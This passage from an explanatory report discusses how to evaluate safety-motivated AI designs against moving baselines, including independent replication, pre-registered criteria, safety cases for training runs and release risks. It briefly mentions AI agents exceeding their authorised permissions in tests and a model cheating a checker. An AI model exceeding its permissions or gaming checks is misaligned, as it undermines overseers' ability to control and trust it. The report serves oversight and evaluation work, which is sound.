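ARIA's experience shows how general progress can make a planned comparison obsolete before anyone runs it. Ammann cites the Capabilities Index of Epoch AI, a research organisation, as one sign of the pace. The index combines scores from many benchmarks, and its best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. An earlier rise of about the same size, from GPT-4 to o1, took 21 months. A design that matched GPT-5 but needed another 13 months of work would have been 17 points behind the best model when it came out.

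The baseline's safety can change just as quickly. GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in OpenAI's test, so a safety advantage measured against GPT-5.6 Sol on that test would have disappeared within one release.

A team needs two baselines. The first stays fixed throughout the project and has the same resources as the safer design, so it shows what the architecture contributes. The second is the best conventional system available when the project ends, and it shows whether anyone would have a reason to choose the new design. Suppose the safer design completes 70% of tasks, the fixed baseline 71% and the newest system 85%. The architecture reduces capability very little, but the product is not competitive. The team would have good grounds to rebuild it with a newer model rather than sell it as it is.

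How easily a team can rebuild depends on the design. CaMeL and the imaginary coding assistant wrap existing models in ordinary software, so their developers can swap in a new model and repeat the tests. A weight-sparse transformer or a Scientist AI Predictor must be retrained each time. If conventional models improve every few months and retraining takes a year, such a design will always compete with systems several releases ahead of the one its developers started from.

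For outsiders, open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, make better fixed baselines than the leading closed models. Researchers can keep an exact copy, train it further and remove its safeguards in a secure setting, and other teams can repeat the comparison years later. But a design that equals the best open model is still as far behind the frontier as that model is. If the best open model were nine months behind and the project took another year, the design would match a level of capability that the leading companies had passed 21 months earlier. The team should therefore also test the newest closed system through its public interface, even though the team can't match the resources used to train that system.

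### Independent checks

A developer's own test is weak evidence even if the developer is honest, because the people who built a system tend to share assumptions about how it might fail. Suppose one in ten proposed designs really has the claimed advantage, and a test detects a real advantage 80% of the time and reports a false one 5% of the time. After one positive result, the chance that the advantage is real is

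$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = 0.64$$

A second positive result raises this probability to about 97% if the second test is fully independent. If the same team repeats the test with the same faulty scoring program, the second result adds almost no evidence.

Fixing the criteria in advance only helps if other people can confirm that nobody changed them later. Before the experiment, the team should therefore deposit the claim, thresholds, scoring program and planned analysis with an outside body, which records the date and publishes them when testing ends. The team should date and explain any later change.

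How much evaluators can learn depends on what they can access. With only a public interface, they can repeat capability tests and try attacks, but they may not be able to tell whether the architecture or a hidden filter stopped an attack. With complete logs, they can also count attempted violations, harmless actions that the system rejected, and human corrections. They need the weights and the surrounding software to remove the constraint, plant faults or train the model further. A company that will not release these could let evaluators work inside its own secure facilities, provided they can publish their findings without its approval.

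Replication can also vary in scope. Reanalysing the logs costs little and can expose errors in scoring or statistics. Running new tests on the same trained system shows whether the result depended on the original tasks. Only retraining from the published recipe can show whether the design works or the developers had a lucky run. This does not require repeating the whole ladder. At the rates assumed above, retraining one model of each design at $10^{23}$ FLOP would cost about $280,000, which a research grant could cover.

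Teams and funders should publish negative results in enough detail for others to learn from them. "The approach did not scale" could mean a fundamental problem, poor tuning or a lack of money, so a report should give the version tested, the compute used, the threshold missed and the fixes tried. ARIA's public explanation of its decision to stop was helpful. The teams ARIA paid to plan the machine-learning work could also publish their proposed measures, baseline results and forecasts, since a later team would face the same questions.

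### Safety cases for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to present a safety case before a frontier training run could continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. Engineers have long used them for projects such as nuclear plants and railways, usually before a plant or line opens. Requiring one during training would move the decision earlier, when the developer can still stop before creating the more capable system.

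A model changes while reviewers are reading the case for it. One solution is for the case to cover a limited amount of further training and forecast what testers will find at the end of it. For example, a developer might plan a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP and forecast that, after a tenth of the training, the system will exceed its permissions on 0.2% to 0.5% of tasks. If testers measure 0.9%, the developer pauses the run, even if that rate would be harmless, because the developer misunderstood the system. The case must also explain how the developer will contain the model during training.

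A safety-motivated architecture could make a safety case easier to write. The developer of the coding assistant could argue mainly from the permission system, which reviewers can attack directly, while the developer of a conventional agent would have to argue from the agent's observed behaviour. If reviewers took three months to accept the conventional case and one month to accept the other, the safer design would be accepted two months sooner. This advantage depends on reviewers being willing to reject weak cases and having the authority to stop a run. If they approve everything, safety cases only add paperwork for both developers.

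Dalrymple had planned to contribute to the UK AI Safety Institute's work on safety cases for Safeguarded AI and similar methods. A proof would be a strong part of such a case, but the developer would still have to defend the world model and the specification.

### Whether small teams can meet the standard

This plan arguably favours large companies. At the rates assumed above, Safeguarded AI's entire £59m budget would not pay for one run of $10^{26}$ FLOP. A university group with a promising design could not complete all four stages, and demanding frontier-scale evidence from it could leave the field to companies that have already invested heavily in conventional systems.

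Different decisions should require different evidence. A team that wants money for a scale ladder should have to show a good matched comparison at modest size, but not that its design works at the frontier, which the later stages are meant to test. A developer that wants to deploy a powerful system should have to meet the full standard, whatever its budget, because a small budget doesn't make a system safer. The same reasoning suggests limiting mandatory safety cases to large runs. A £2m case would add perhaps 2% to the cost of a $140 million run but triple the cost of a £1m prototype.

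Small teams can also divide the work. One group can build the design, another the baseline, and a third can carry out the attacks, with open-weight models as common starting points. This also makes the comparison more independent.

It is still unclear who would pay for the near-frontier run. A company with a successful conventional system has little reason to spend $140 million on a rival design, particularly if the result might show that its own product is less safe than it could be. ARIA's second *Safeguarded AI* call of 2025, worth £18m, required applicants to find at least £3.6m from other sources. A condition like this tests whether anyone else believes in the project, but it also favours teams with wealthy contacts. Governments could instead offer computing time to any design that passes an independently checked scale ladder, or promise to buy the finished system if it meets published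 thresholds.

### Whether a demonstration would spread the wrong thing

With any successful public demonstration, not just one of a cognitive emulation, imitators might copy the capability and omit the safeguards. A method for training systems that reliably meet any specification would also help someone whose specification was harmful. Dalrymple therefore wanted the machine-learning work done in a secure environment, with strict confidentiality and a review before any release, so that its results would not "proliferate irreversibly". But he wanted the modelling language and proof checker to be open to everyone, partly because rival countries or companies might need to check one another's proofs.

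The new programme emphasises openness more. ARIA plans to release its tools as open source, and Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will use them to train their next models. A model can't easily cheat a proof checker, because a proof must cover every case while ordinary tests cover only some. Training on the checker's feedback could produce more reliable code, but it could also produce models that are generally better at reasoning and programming, and nothing would oblige their developers to use those abilities behind a gatekeeper. ARIA argues that this risk is acceptable because powerful AI is spreading anyway and verified software helps defenders more than attackers. The first claim seems right, but the second is still a hypothesis, which the cybersecurity projects are meant to test.

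Secrecy, however, makes independent checks harder. To reduce this problem, a team can usually publish the criteria, test results, failures and proof checker, which others need to judge the claim, while withholding the weights and training recipe, which others could use to copy the system. Evaluators with secure access can confirm the rest.

Testing the system without the constraint can help the team decide how much to release. If the system becomes much more capable, the team should restrict the recipe before starting the scale ladder. If it works worse, the case for open publication is much stronger. The team should decide while the models are still small, because it cannot take back a published recipe.
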